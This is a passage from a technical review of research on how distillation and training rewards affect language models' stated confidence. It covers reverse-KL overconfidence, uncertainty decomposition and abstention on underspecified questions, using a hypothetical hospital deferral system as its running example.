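The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, and accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under the ordinary reward. The gain is less clear for deferral, where ranking matters more than calibration. On HotpotQA, the token probabilities, which the model produces anyway, ranked answers slightly better than the trained confidence did. The trained confidence ranked better on the unfamiliar sets, but its expected calibration error (ECE) there was 0.21, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is still large. The linear probe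 was well calibrated on HotpotQA but badly calibrated elsewhere. When training used mathematics instead, the second model ranked familiar problems clearly better than the trained confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67, but it requires running another large model.

Changing the reward improved calibration more than asking the model to analyse its own uncertainty. With the ordinary reward, adding that analysis only lowered the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.03 with the analysis and 0.09 without it, but skipping it reduced the output from 249 tokens per answer to 113. That could be a reasonable trade for a student model that has to be fast.

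### Objections to the reward

Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together puts the two in conflict. They prove that, in an overconfident model, a training step that improves accuracy worsens calibration if confidence and correctness are positively related. This is compatible with the result of Damani and colleagues, which describes the best possible model rather than how training reaches it. However, the proof holds the model's accuracy fixed when computing the effect on calibration. Better answers would bring accuracy closer to the stated confidence, so the conflict may be weaker than the proof implies.

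Ma and colleagues did find a loss of accuracy. On five sets of mathematics problems, a version that rewards the reasoning and the confidence statement separately was 4.3% more accurate than the method of Damani and colleagues, and about as accurate as ordinary training. Damani and colleagues had found losses of less than one percentage point, so the size of the loss seems to depend on the model and the task. The larger figure also comes from a test of Ma and colleagues' own method against a rival.

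*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points to an overlap in the rewards. Right and wrong answers both earn 0 when stated with a confidence of 0. Because that is the lowest reward for a right answer and the highest for a wrong one, learning may be unstable and depend on the mix of training questions. The paper proposes giving every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0.

Both Damani's and Ma's methods still have the model write its confidence as text, which creates a further problem. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that models trained with these methods mostly used a few confidence values and gave the same values to right and wrong answers. The same limitation left Flash-Lite without a useful cutoff. Their method reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and measures confidence as the probability of the first relative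 to the second. This measure can vary continuously, and training can adjust it directly instead of rewarding whichever number the model wrote. Fan and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration than the earlier methods on mathematics and code, though here again the researchers were testing their own method.

A model can also learn to signal doubt by declining to answer, rather than by giving a number. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for correctly judging whether its draft answer is reliable, and for saying "I don't know" when none of 16 attempts at a question succeeds. An ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model got 83.4% of a set of school mathematics problems right. The trained version answered 93.8% of the problems and got 90.6% of the ones it answered right. But a model that only answers or declines gives the hospital a single point on the risk-coverage curve,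 so the hospital can't adjust a cutoff when the pharmacist has more or less time.

The guarantee of honesty also depends on the grading. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that the guarantee assumes each question has one fixed answer and that the grader always marks the same answer the same way. Mathematics problems and computer code come close to meeting these assumptions, but many questions about doses do not. If the amplified system does the grading, even perfectly calibrated confidence only gives the probability that this system will mark the answer correct.

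## What distillation does to the student's calibration

A student learns its confidence from the same training data as its answers. If it is trained on the forward KL divergence, or on $-\log p_S$ of a sampled answer, its expected loss is lowest when it gives each answer the same probability as the teacher does. When a well-trained student puts 0.9 on "halve the dose", the 0.9 is therefore an estimate of how often the teacher would give that answer. This can differ from the probability that the answer is right, which is what a hospital needs when deciding what to defer.

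Distillation trains the student to predict how likely the teacher is to give an answer, which differs from how likely that answer is to be correct if the teacher is overconfident. Even with a well-calibrated teacher, the student may be miscalibrated because it sees too few answers to learn how much they vary, or because the teacher relies on information the student doesn't have.

### One sampled answer per question

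In the earlier drug question, the amplified system gave "halve it" a probability of 0.90, "keep it" 0.08 and "stop the drug" 0.02. If the training data contain one sampled answer to this question, a student that memorises it will give that answer a probability near 1. The sampled answer is usually "halve it", but one time in fifty it is "stop the drug", and the student learns it with the same certainty.

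How much doubt the student loses depends on how well it generalises. If the data contain 100 questions that the student treats as alike, about 90 of the answers will be "halve it" and about 8 "keep it", so the student can learn the spread from the group. A rare question has few others like it, so the loss of doubt is likely to be worst on unusual questions, where the student is also more likely to be wrong.

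Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, looked for this effect in two small language models from 2019. They trained ten DistilGPT2 students on a GPT-2 teacher's answers to biomedical questions, with one sampled answer per question. They then drew 1,000 responses from each model, and the students' responses varied noticeably less in meaning than the teacher's.

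Their explanation uses entropy, written $H$. Suppose nine of ten students are certain of "halve it" and the tenth is certain of "keep it". The average of their predictions shows some doubt, but no single student has any. In general, the average entropy of separate students can't exceed the entropy of their averaged prediction. If the averaged prediction is also no more spread out than the teacher's, then

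$$\mathbb{E}[H(p_S)] \le H(\mathbb{E}[p_S]) \le H(p_T).$$

The second inequality is an assumption. It held for at least 99.96% of the questions Cui and Pei tested, although they used variation in meaning as a stand-in for entropy.

Some of their other results don't fit this account. When they trained 20 students on one shared set of teacher answers, the students varied slightly more than the teacher. Cui and Pei argue that the theorem doesn't apply there, because a fixed set of answers has no entropy. But each student in the first experiment also learned from one answer per question, so it is hard to see why the results should differ.

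For deferral, whether the student varies on the same questions as the teacher matters more than the total amount of variation. The student mostly didn't, as differences in the teacher's variation between questions explained only about 7% of the differences in the student's, compared with 15% for a student trained on the correct answers without a teacher.

Cui and Pei's experiments with simple classifiers give clearer evidence that distillation reduces uncertainty, although they interpret the results differently. The students learned only the teacher's most likely answer to each question. In one task, predicting the type of forest on a plot of land from map data with logistic regression, the teacher's average entropy was 0.800 and the student's was 0.408, while their accuracies were almost identical, at 71.75% and 71.69%.

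The student lost about half its entropy without becoming more accurate. Cui and Pei report that the difference is not significant because the ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages overlap, but those ranges describe how much individual cases vary. With 10,000 test cases, each average is precise to within about 0.003. Small neural networks also lost about half their entropy on the same task. On several easier tasks, the entropy hardly changed.

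The ranking of answers by entropy suffered less. On the forest task, the neural network teacher's entropy was about 1.05 standard deviations higher on its wrong answers than on its right ones, and the student's was about 0.72 higher. A cutoff on the student's entropy would still catch errors, though less efficiently, but a hospital that kept the teacher's cutoff would defer far too few cases.

### Differences between students

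Chance affects which student the hospital gets, and one student's confidence may not reflect this. Cui and Pei work out the effect exactly for linear regression. If the teacher's answers contain random noise with variance $\sigma_T^2$, and $X$ is the table of training inputs, the student's fitted coefficients $\hat\theta_S$ vary from one training run to another by

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_S) = \sigma_T^2\,(X^\top X)^{-1}.$$

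Doubling the noise variance doubles the variance between students. Cui and Pei confirmed this by training 1,000 students at each noise level to predict house prices. In small neural networks, the variance between students grew faster than the noise. Each of these students outputs a single number, with no indication that another student might have given a different one.

When the student language models started from identical weights, making the teacher's sampling more random had little effect on how similar they were to one another. But small random changes to the starting weights made the students less similar both to one another and to the teacher.

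That result may exaggerate the problem in practice. Adding noise to a pretrained model's weights can simply damage the model, whereas a hospital would probably start every training run from the same published weights. The 20 students that shared both their starting weights and their training answers were almost identical. (Whether the hospital could use disagreement between students to decide what to defer is a separate question.)

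### Training on several answers

Cui and Pei's first remedy is to collect $k$ answers to each training question and average them. If the noise in the answers is independent, averaging reduces its variance from $\sigma_T^2$ to $\sigma_T^2/k$. In linear regression, the variance between students falls in proportion, so four answers per question would halve the typical error.

Averaging numbers makes students more alike, but it doesn't teach them doubt. If half the answers recommend 100 mg and half recommend 400 mg, the student learns to say 250 mg, which nobody recommended, and sees no sign of the disagreement. Written answers allow a better approach, which is to train on all of them separately:

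$$L = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_S\big(y^{(i)} \mid x\big).$$

The student then sees that the teacher's answers vary.

A second remedy combines the teacher's average answer with the student's own, and gives more weight to whichever varies less. The teacher's weight is

$$w_T = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_S^2},$$

where $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the student's answers. If the teacher's variance is 4 and the student's is 1, the teacher gets a weight of 0.2. This produces the least noisy training target, but a student that keeps repeating the same wrong dose would train mostly on its own mistake.

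In the language models, training on five separate answers instead of one raised the students' average similarity to the reference answers from 0.319 to 0.353. The teacher's variation explained 14% of the student's, up from 7%. The weighted method raised this to 15%, which only matched the student that had no teacher. The variance between students rose from 0.015 to 0.017, so the reduction Cui and Pei proved for linear regression did not appear here.

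The remedy also takes a lot of time when the teacher is an amplified system. The pharmacist would need an hour and forty minutes to answer each training question five times, at twenty minutes an answer.

### A teacher that is too confident

More samples don't help if the teacher is confident in wrong answers. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (Brown and Russell, 2026) gives an example from algebra word problems with five answer choices. The teacher was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and the student was a classifier with 86 million.

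One study compared ordinary distillation with a method that does not use the teacher's stated answer. A probe, here a small neural network, predicts the correct choice from the teacher's activations at all 28 layers, and the student learns from the probe's probabilities.

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 |
| Student taught by the teacher's outputs | 48% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
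| Probe on the teacher's activations | 52% | 50.3% | 1.7 |
| Student taught by the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6.1 |

The ordinary student inherited much, but not all, of the teacher's overconfidence. A small student often can't predict which answer the teacher will give, so training with the loss spreads its probability more widely. The probe was more accurate than the teacher and much better calibrated, and the student distilled from it was far less overconfident than the ordinary student.

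Brown and Russell attribute the improvement to uncertainty in the teacher's activations that its outputs don't reflect. But the probe also learned from the correct answers, which alone could explain the better calibration. A fairer comparison would use the same correct answers to adjust the temperature of the teacher's output probabilities before distilling them. Their paper doesn't include that test, or a confidence figure for a student trained directly on the correct answers, whose 29.3% accuracy was close to that of the probe's student.

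The result is weak evidence about deferral. Guessing would get 20% of these problems right, so neither student had learned much. Brown and Russell report only average confidence, not how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

A hospital could have specialists check a sample of its amplified system's answers, even though it could not attach a probe to the whole system because part of it is a human pharmacist. If only 85% of the answers given with 95% confidence were right, the hospital could lower the stated confidence in the training data before distilling.

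Teachers vary widely in how much their confidence needs correcting. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, asked twelve large models to answer chemistry questions and state their confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average confidence was 99.7%, but it got 71.9% of answers right. GPT-5.4 averaged 80.2% confidence and got 72.9% right. For Claude Opus 4.6, both figures were 83.8%. Zhang and colleagues describe a "scaling law of miscalibration", in which more capable models remain overconfident. Most of the models they tested were overconfident, but Claude Opus 4.6's result shows that a highly capable model need not be.

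### A teacher that has seen the answer

Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on a third problem, which can arise even when the teacher's confidence is justified. They studied self-distillation, in which one model is both student and teacher. The student receives only the question $x$, while the teacher also receives helpful information $z$, such as an expert's solution. The student writes an answer followed by a confidence between 0 and 1. Training uses reverse KL to move the student's probabilities for every token, including the confidence, towards the teacher's.

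Let $\mu(x)$ be the student's chance of answering correctly and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the chance given the extra information $z$. The student can't calculate $\mu_T(x,z)$ because it isn't given $z$. Zhang and colleagues prove that its best estimate under squared error is $\mu(x)$. Training can't remove the remaining error, $\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(\mu_T(x,z) \mid x)]$.

That result alone doesn't imply overconfidence, since $\mu(x)$ is the confidence the student should state. Zhang and colleagues identify two other causes. One is that the teacher's extra information is selected to be helpful. If it raises the teacher's success rate above the student's, the teacher's confidence is too high a target for the student. This follows almost directly from assuming the higher success rate, but that assumption is reasonable for a teacher that has just read a correct solution.

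The other cause is reverse KL, which makes the student sharpen its predictions to match a teacher that has less doubt. A small calculation shows how. Suppose a question looks the same for many patients, 75% of whom need the dose halved while the rest need the full dose. The teacher sees each patient's kidney result and puts 0.99 on the right answer. The student sees only the question. Under forward KL, the student learns the average of the teacher's probabilities for "halve it":

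$$0.75 \times 0.99 + 0.25 \times 0.01 = 0.745.$$

This is almost exactly how often "halve it" is right. Under reverse KL, the student instead learns

$$p_S(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log p_T(y \mid x, z)]\big),$$

which puts 0.91 on "halve it". The student is now overconfident by 16 points, although there was nothing wrong with the teacher's confidence.

The confidence these students state may also have a simpler explanation. In one of the two methods Zhang and colleagues tested, the expert's solution in the teacher's prompt ended with a stated confidence of 1.0, so the teacher could have copied that number. In principle, a teacher that is given the right answer could instead assign low confidence to the student's wrong attempts, which would train the student to state low confidence in the kinds of answers it gets wrong.

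### What happened to the gap

Zhang and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, on chemistry questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request. They used two existing self-distillation methods: SDFT, in which the teacher sees an expert's solution, and SDPO, in which it sees one of the model's own successful attempts. Each cell below gives the average stated confidence, followed by how many percentage points it was above accuracy.

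| Model and task | Before distillation | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | 0.897, 58.7 | 0.972, 48.1 | 0.935, 12.9 |
| Qwen, tools | 0.971, 32.4 | 0.996, 32.0 | 0.973, 31.1 |
| Olmo, chemistry | 0.831, 49.3 | 0.882, 43.0 | 0.949, 31.9 |
| Olmo, tools | 0.911, 36.7 | 0.981, 30.5 | 0.985, 30.5 |

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, distillation shrank the overconfidence gap in all eight comparisons, although they write that it widened the gap. Confidence rose every time, but accuracy rose more. With SDFT, Qwen's accuracy in chemistry went from 31.0% to 49.1%, while its average confidence rose by less than eight points.

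Distillation can still make confidence less useful for deferral, because scores close to 1 leave little room to separate right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measure this separation as the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Unlike AUROC, this measure gives no credit for ties. For Qwen on the tool task, SDFT lowered it from 0.396 to 0.085. Even if every remaining pair were tied, the AUROC would be only 0.54, so confidence was almost useless for choosing what to defer.

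The damage was not consistent, however. Across the two models and two tasks, SDFT lowered the ranking score twice and raised it twice.

### Using the student's own success rate

The remedy Zhang and colleagues propose is to keep learning answers from the teacher while learning confidence from the student's own record. For each training question, the method works as follows:

1. The student attempts the question eight times without the extra information.
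2. A checker marks the attempts. If five are right, the confidence target is 0.625.
3. This number replaces the stated confidence in both the student's answer and the teacher's prompt.
4. The student trains on the revised answer with the same reverse-KL loss as before.

The method re-estimates the success rate as the student improves. It also takes less computation at run time than asking the student every question several times, because the student learns to state that rate in a single answer. SDPO already generates several attempts per question, so it only has to grade them, while SDFT also has to generate the additional attempts.

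With four or fewer attempts, the students remained overconfident. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the coarse targets, since a single attempt can only give 0 or 1. The reverse-KL loss may also contribute, because it pushes the student towards the more common of two extreme targets instead of their average.

The method worked well on tasks like those in training. Adding it to SDFT cut Qwen's expected calibration error (ECE) in chemistry from 0.486 to 0.266 and raised the strict ranking score from 0.387 to 0.599. On the tool task, the ranking score rose from 0.085 to 0.555. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. Adding the method to SDPO gave Qwen an accuracy of 80.3% in chemistry and an ECE of 0.141. The scoring-rule reward of Damani and colleagues gave almost the same ECE but an accuracy of 65.8%. Here too, the researchers were comparing their own method with a rival.

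In one of their examples, a user asked for the text of a Bible verse. Both the ordinary student and the one trained on its own success rate chose the right tool but added settings the user had not requested, which made their answers wrong. The ordinary student's confidence was 1.00, while the other student's was 0.10, which is below any sensible cutoff for deferral.

The improvement was smaller when Zhang and colleagues trained a student on one task and tested it on the other:

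| Model | Trained on | Tested on | ECE, SDFT | ECE, own success rate | Ranking, SDFT | Ranking, own success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | tools | chemistry | 0.599 | 0.358 | 0.353 | 0.348 |
| Olmo | tools | chemistry | 0.574 | 0.371 | 0.287 | 0.411 |
| Qwen | chemistry | tools | 0.329 | 0.307 | 0.166 | 0.332 |
| Olmo | chemistry | tools | 0.381 | 0.320 | 0.360 | 0.428 |

Calibration improved in every row, but the remaining errors are large, and the strict ranking score in the first row did not improve. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a general skill of turning internal uncertainty into reliable confidence. In the first row, the student's average confidence was 0.334 and its accuracy was 44.3%, a gap of only 11 points. The ECE of 0.358 means that there are much larger errors in both directions, which partly cancel out in the averages. A hospital that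 looked only at the averages would think the student was slightly too cautious.

Zhang and colleagues also trained students on one task and then the other. After Qwen was trained on tools and then chemistry, its ECE in chemistry was 0.513 with SDFT and 0.126 with the new method. They call SDFT's failure "calibration forgetting", but they tested each student on the task it had learned last, and forgetting would show up on the task it had learned first. The result still suggests that repeated rounds of ordinary distillation can leave a student's confidence poorly calibrated, which matters for a loop that trains a new student every round.

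The paper suggests using small models trained this way as the first stage of a cascade, but it doesn't test this. A test is needed because these models can be underconfident. In the paper's own example, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was right about 58% of the time but had an average confidence of only about 0.3. That is safer than a constant confidence of 1, but a hospital that applied Chow's rule to these numbers would defer many questions the student could have answered correctly.

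### Whether an amplified system causes the same mismatch

None of these studies distilled an amplified system, so we can only infer how doing so would affect the student's confidence. The mismatch seems likely wherever the amplified system looks up facts that the student won't have. If an earlier student reads the patient's kidney results during training and the new student sees only the nurse's question, the calculation above applies. The simplest remedy is to include those results in the new student's input.

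A teacher's intermediate work can have the same effect as a fact hidden from the student, though this is less obvious. When the pharmacist splits a question into parts, the answers to those parts may follow entirely from the question. A reasoner with unlimited time could reproduce them, so they add no information in the sense that Zhang and colleagues' proofs require. But a fast student can't reproduce them, and the teacher may give different answers, each with near certainty, to two questions that look alike to the student.

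The effect on calibration depends on the loss and on the kind of confidence. Suppose a student in Christiano's permutation task trains on questions with too many steps for it to follow. The right answers look random to it, so training on sampled answers should lead it to spread its probability over many of the 64 items. Its token probabilities would then correctly reflect its uncertainty, at least if it doesn't memorise the training questions. Training with reverse KL could instead make it overconfident in one answer whenever some answers are more common than others.

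Confidence stated in words is more dangerous. Suppose the amplified system takes twenty minutes per question, writes "98% sure" each time, and is right 98% of the time. A student trained to copy the whole response will also learn to write "98% sure", whichever loss the hospital uses. If the student is right 80% of the time, it is overconfident by 18 percentage points, even though the confidence statements in its training data were well calibrated.

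Unlike the teachers that Zhang and colleagues studied, an amplified system has not seen the correct answer, so its confidence can reflect real uncertainty about hard questions. The hospital would lose some of this advantage if it discarded the training answers that later proved wrong, because the remaining examples would make the questions look easier than they were.

The success-rate method could fit the loop well. Eight attempts by the student take about eight seconds, and the amplified system has already spent twenty minutes on the question. The hospital may have no separate checker, but Zhang and colleagues tested a version that works without one, by counting how many of the student's attempts agree with an answer from the better-informed teacher. For Qwen with SDFT, this version gave an ECE of 0.271 in chemistry and 0.240 on the tool task, compared with 0.266 and 0.228 when a checker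 marked the attempts.

In the loop, the amplified system's answer would replace the teacher's. The target would then be the student's chance of agreeing with the amplified system, which is a useful guide to how much distillation has lost on that question. It can't reveal mistakes they share, because all eight of the student's attempts would agree with the amplified system and the student would learn to state a confidence of 1.

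## Doubt the stronger system can resolve and doubt it cannot

Suppose a student assigns a probability of 0.5 both to a fair coin landing heads and to an obscure antifungal drug leaving the body through the kidneys. Deferring the coin question doesn't help, because the pharmacist can only guess too, but the pharmacist probably knows the answer about the drug or can look it up. Since the student's probability is the same for both, a cutoff on that probability would defer both questions or neither. Asking the student repeatedly doesn't distinguish them either, because its answers to each question would split about evenly, giving a semantic entropy of about 1 bit.

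### Splitting the entropy

Researchers call doubt aleatoric if it remains however much anyone knows, and epistemic if more knowledge or computation would remove it. A common way to separate the two is to ask several models the same question. If model $m$ of $M$ gives the answers the probabilities $p_m$, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

$$H\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\Big] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H[p_m] + I.$$

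The first part is the average entropy of the separate models, which researchers usually treat as the aleatoric share. The second, $I$, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. It measures how much the models disagree, and researchers usually treat it as the epistemic share. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) used this split to choose which training data to collect.

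Here is the split for two models on the two questions:

| Question | Predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Drug | 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

With a single model, $I$ is always zero, as *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) notes, so a hospital with one student can't use this method. (The next section covers where the other models might come from.)

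Even disagreement among several models doesn't reliably predict whether deferral would help. If two students are too small to follow a twelve-step question in Christiano's permutation task, both may spread their probability evenly over all 64 items. Then $I$ is zero, although the amplified system could answer the question. Two students might also disagree strongly about an unstudied interaction between new drugs, which would make $I$ high even though the pharmacist can't help.

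### Doubt that this stronger system would remove

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the best choice its current beliefs allow. The reducible part is the amount by which new data would lower that loss on average, so it depends on the loss, how the decision-maker learns from data, and the data's source. Mutual information is only an estimate of the reducible part, and it was often far off in simple simulations with little data.

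When a student defers, the new data is the stronger system's answer, and the student "learns" from it by adopting it. The doubt that this particular system would remove is therefore the amount by which it is more likely than the student to be right,

$$p_A(x) - p_S(x),$$

which is the difference that the two-model rule compares with the cost of deferring. For the coin it is zero. If the pharmacist is right about 95% of obscure drugs, it is 0.45 for the question about the antifungal. The same student would have less resolvable doubt if the hospital replaced the pharmacist with someone who knew less.

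Other kinds of doubt need other responses:

| Question | What would remove the doubt | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| How does this obscure drug leave the body? | The pharmacist's knowledge | Defer |
| Do these two new drugs interact? | A study that nobody has done | Say that the evidence is missing |
| What dose should this child get? (The nurse has not given the child's weight.) | The nurse | Ask for the weight |
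| Will this patient get a rash? | Only waiting to see | Give the odds |

A student often can't tell whether a drug interaction is unstudied or just missing from its training. In those cases it should probably defer, because the pharmacist can at least find out which it is.

### Predicting where a larger model is confident

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether, when a small model is uncertain about the next token in ordinary text, its activations show if a larger model would be uncertain too. Only one continuation is likely after "Vänern is the largest lake in", so uncertainty there reflects missing knowledge. After "Vänern is", a larger model would also be uncertain, because many continuations are reasonable.

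The two models' entropies tend to rise and fall together, so a probe could do well just by measuring the small model's entropy. To prevent this, the team compared tokens on which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. On half of them the large model's entropy was close to zero, and on the other half it was also between 2 and 3 bits. They also matched the two halves by the preceding token, because almost any model has high entropy after a full stop.

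Linear probes on LLaMA 7B predicted which half a token belonged to with an AUROC of 0.94 when the larger model had 30 billion parameters and 0.93 when it had 65 billion. A cutoff on the small model's entropy scored 0.54 in both cases. The probe for the 30-billion-parameter comparison was trained only on Wikipedia articles, but it scored 0.82 on code and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums. For Pythia, a weaker model family, the probe scored 0.87 on Wikipedia and 0.67 on code.

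The task would be harder in use than these scores suggest, because the test left out tokens on which the large model was moderately sure. When the team included them and split all the tokens at 1 bit, accuracy with the 65-billion-parameter model fell from about 85% to about 75%. The test sets also contained equal numbers of each kind of token. Suppose only 10 of a hospital's 100 doubtful questions are resolvable, and a probe is right 75% of the time on both kinds. The probe would defer seven or eight of the resolvable questions and 22 or 23 that the pharmacist could not resolve.

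Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training. They showed the small model a passage followed by one of its own guesses, then showed it the passage again and checked whether it repeated the guess. They expected a model that lacks a fact to repeat the guess, and a model that knows many continuations are possible to ignore it. The method's AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, but close to chance for Pythia.

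A hospital could train a similar probe by asking the amplified system each training question several times and recording whether its answers agree. This doesn't require independently checked answers, as learning where the pharmacist makes mistakes would. But the probe would predict where the amplified system is consistent, which includes questions it consistently gets wrong.

### Learning from pairs of answers

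*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) changed what the student learns to predict. Its example is a model that gives a coin a 50% chance of heads. The model may have learned that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to tell which of two oppositely biased coins it has. Half the tosses are heads either way, so training data with one toss per coin can't separate the two cases, but data with two tosses per coin can.

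The method therefore collects two independent answers to each question. The student predicts the first answer, then sees it and predicts the second. If it already knows how the expert's answers vary, seeing the first one doesn't help. Otherwise it can improve its second prediction by copying, which Johnson and colleagues call cheating. Let $p_1(y)$ be the student's probability that the first answer is $y$, and $p_2(y \mid y)$ its probability that the second is also $y$ after seeing the first. The amount of cheating is

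$$V(y) = p_1(y)\,\big(p_2(y \mid y) - p_1(y)\big).$$

For coins known to be fair, both probabilities are 0.5 and $V$ is zero. Suppose instead that half the coins land heads 90% of the time, the other half do so 10% of the time, and the student can't tell them apart. The probability that two tosses of the same coin both land heads is $(0.9^2 + 0.1^2)/2 = 0.41$. After one head, the chance of another is $0.41/0.5 = 0.82$, so $V = 0.5 \times (0.82 - 0.5) = 0.16$. The square root of $V$ is 0.4, which is the difference between each coin's true chance of heads and the student's estimate of 0.5.

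This works in general because the chance that both answers are $y$ is the average of $p(y)^2$ over the questions the student can't tell apart. Subtracting the square of the average $p(y)$ leaves the variance of $p(y)$. The proof requires the student's predictions of pairs to be calibrated, but it doesn't require the student to be large enough to learn the right answers.

That makes the method attractive for distilled students, since several small models can all learn the same poor approximation and so show little disagreement. Johnson and colleagues tested this on photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The models had to predict what share of people chose each label and estimate their own squared error. In a harder version, the team added categories and scrambled the centre of each image.

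| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder | Actual, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| One network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| The same, with an improved design | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight networks' actual error almost tripled on the harder version, but their disagreement did not change.

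In another test, an expert crossed a frozen lake knowing which patch of ice was unsafe, while the student could see the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, ordinary imitation would have led the student to cross at random. The student trained on pairs instead rejected the routes across the lake and took the safe way round. A student distilled from an amplified system is in a similar position when that system has read kidney results the student won't see.

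Results on written answers were mixed. When a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π, the ratio $p_1(y)/p_2(y \mid y)$ filtered out false statements at least as well as token probabilities or agreement among repeated answers. This ratio can't exceed 1 for a calibrated model, but here it sometimes did, reaching about 10,000 for a few malformed statements.

For the amplification loop, pairs of answers to the same question come close to measuring resolvable doubt directly. If the pharmacist would give the same dose every time but the student doesn't know which, seeing one answer helps a great deal in predicting the next. It doesn't help if the pharmacist chooses afresh each time between two equally good antibiotics. The method requires a second answer to each training question and, like the probe, misses errors that the amplified system makes consistently.

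Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extended the idea to any number of answers per question. In their example, a model assigns a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. Two independent doctors will disagree about half of the X-rays if the images are truly ambiguous, but will always agree if each image is clear to a doctor and only the model is uncertain. With $k$ answers per question, the model can learn the full range of possible cases with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. For some measures of uncertainty, two answers are enough. The paper describes distillation as a good setting for the method because the student's designers can query the teacher as often as they like.

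### Questions that should go back to the user

A nurse might ask for a child's dose without giving the child's weight, which is needed to calculate it. A pharmacist would phone the ward, but a stronger system that can't ask for the weight might assume a typical one. If it assumes the same weight every time, its answers will agree, and both the probes and the pair method would count the doubt as resolvable.

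Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that more training can't remove this kind of doubt, because the user hasn't supplied the information needed. They cite an earlier finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google searches were ambiguous.

Language models often detect that a question lacks necessary information but answer it anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured this in two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, is a distilled model. The questions covered mathematics, history, science and medical diagnosis, and another language model judged whether the written reasoning identified the missing information.

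Gu and colleagues compared two remedies. They either instructed the model to check for missing information first, or trained it to state whether the question is answerable and to stop there if it isn't.

| Model | Method | Noticed the gap | Declined to answer | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek | Instruction | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
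| DeepSeek | Training | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen | None | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen | Instruction | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen | Training | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

After training, both models declined to answer almost every time they detected a gap, partly because the format rewards them for stopping once they have written "unanswerable". Detecting the gap remains harder. The trained Qwen model still missed 27% of the gaps, about the same as with the instruction alone.

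The trained DeepSeek model also declined 7.6% of the questions it could have answered. If 50 of a hospital's 1,000 weekly questions lacked essential information, a student with these rates would return about 44 of them to the nurses, along with about 72 that needed no clarification. The hospital might accept that if a nurse can reply in a few seconds, but not if each return delays treatment.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models from six families were worse than people at recognising when to abstain. The comparison somewhat favours the people, who chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to decline in their own words. But the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models did not show this weakness overall, which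 suggests training for reasoning contributes to it.

The models usually identified what information was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning anyway. Penalising the reasoning after that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. In a hospital, a student model could therefore send a question back to the nurse before spending time on an answer it shouldn't give.

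### Whether the division makes sense for language models

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic doubt is ill defined, especially for models that hold conversations. Suppose only two explanations of the data remain, one implying that the answer is certainly yes and the other that it is certainly no. Epistemic doubt is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between the explanations, but close to zero if it is defined by how many remain. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) had already argued that average entropy and mutual information are unsuitable measures of the two kinds of doubt.

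A student that is too small for its task raises a similar problem. Some of its errors would remain even with unlimited training data, but a larger model could avoid them. The type of doubt can also change during a conversation. If the child's weight is missing, the right dose is uncertain for any model, but getting the weight from the nurse can resolve that doubt.

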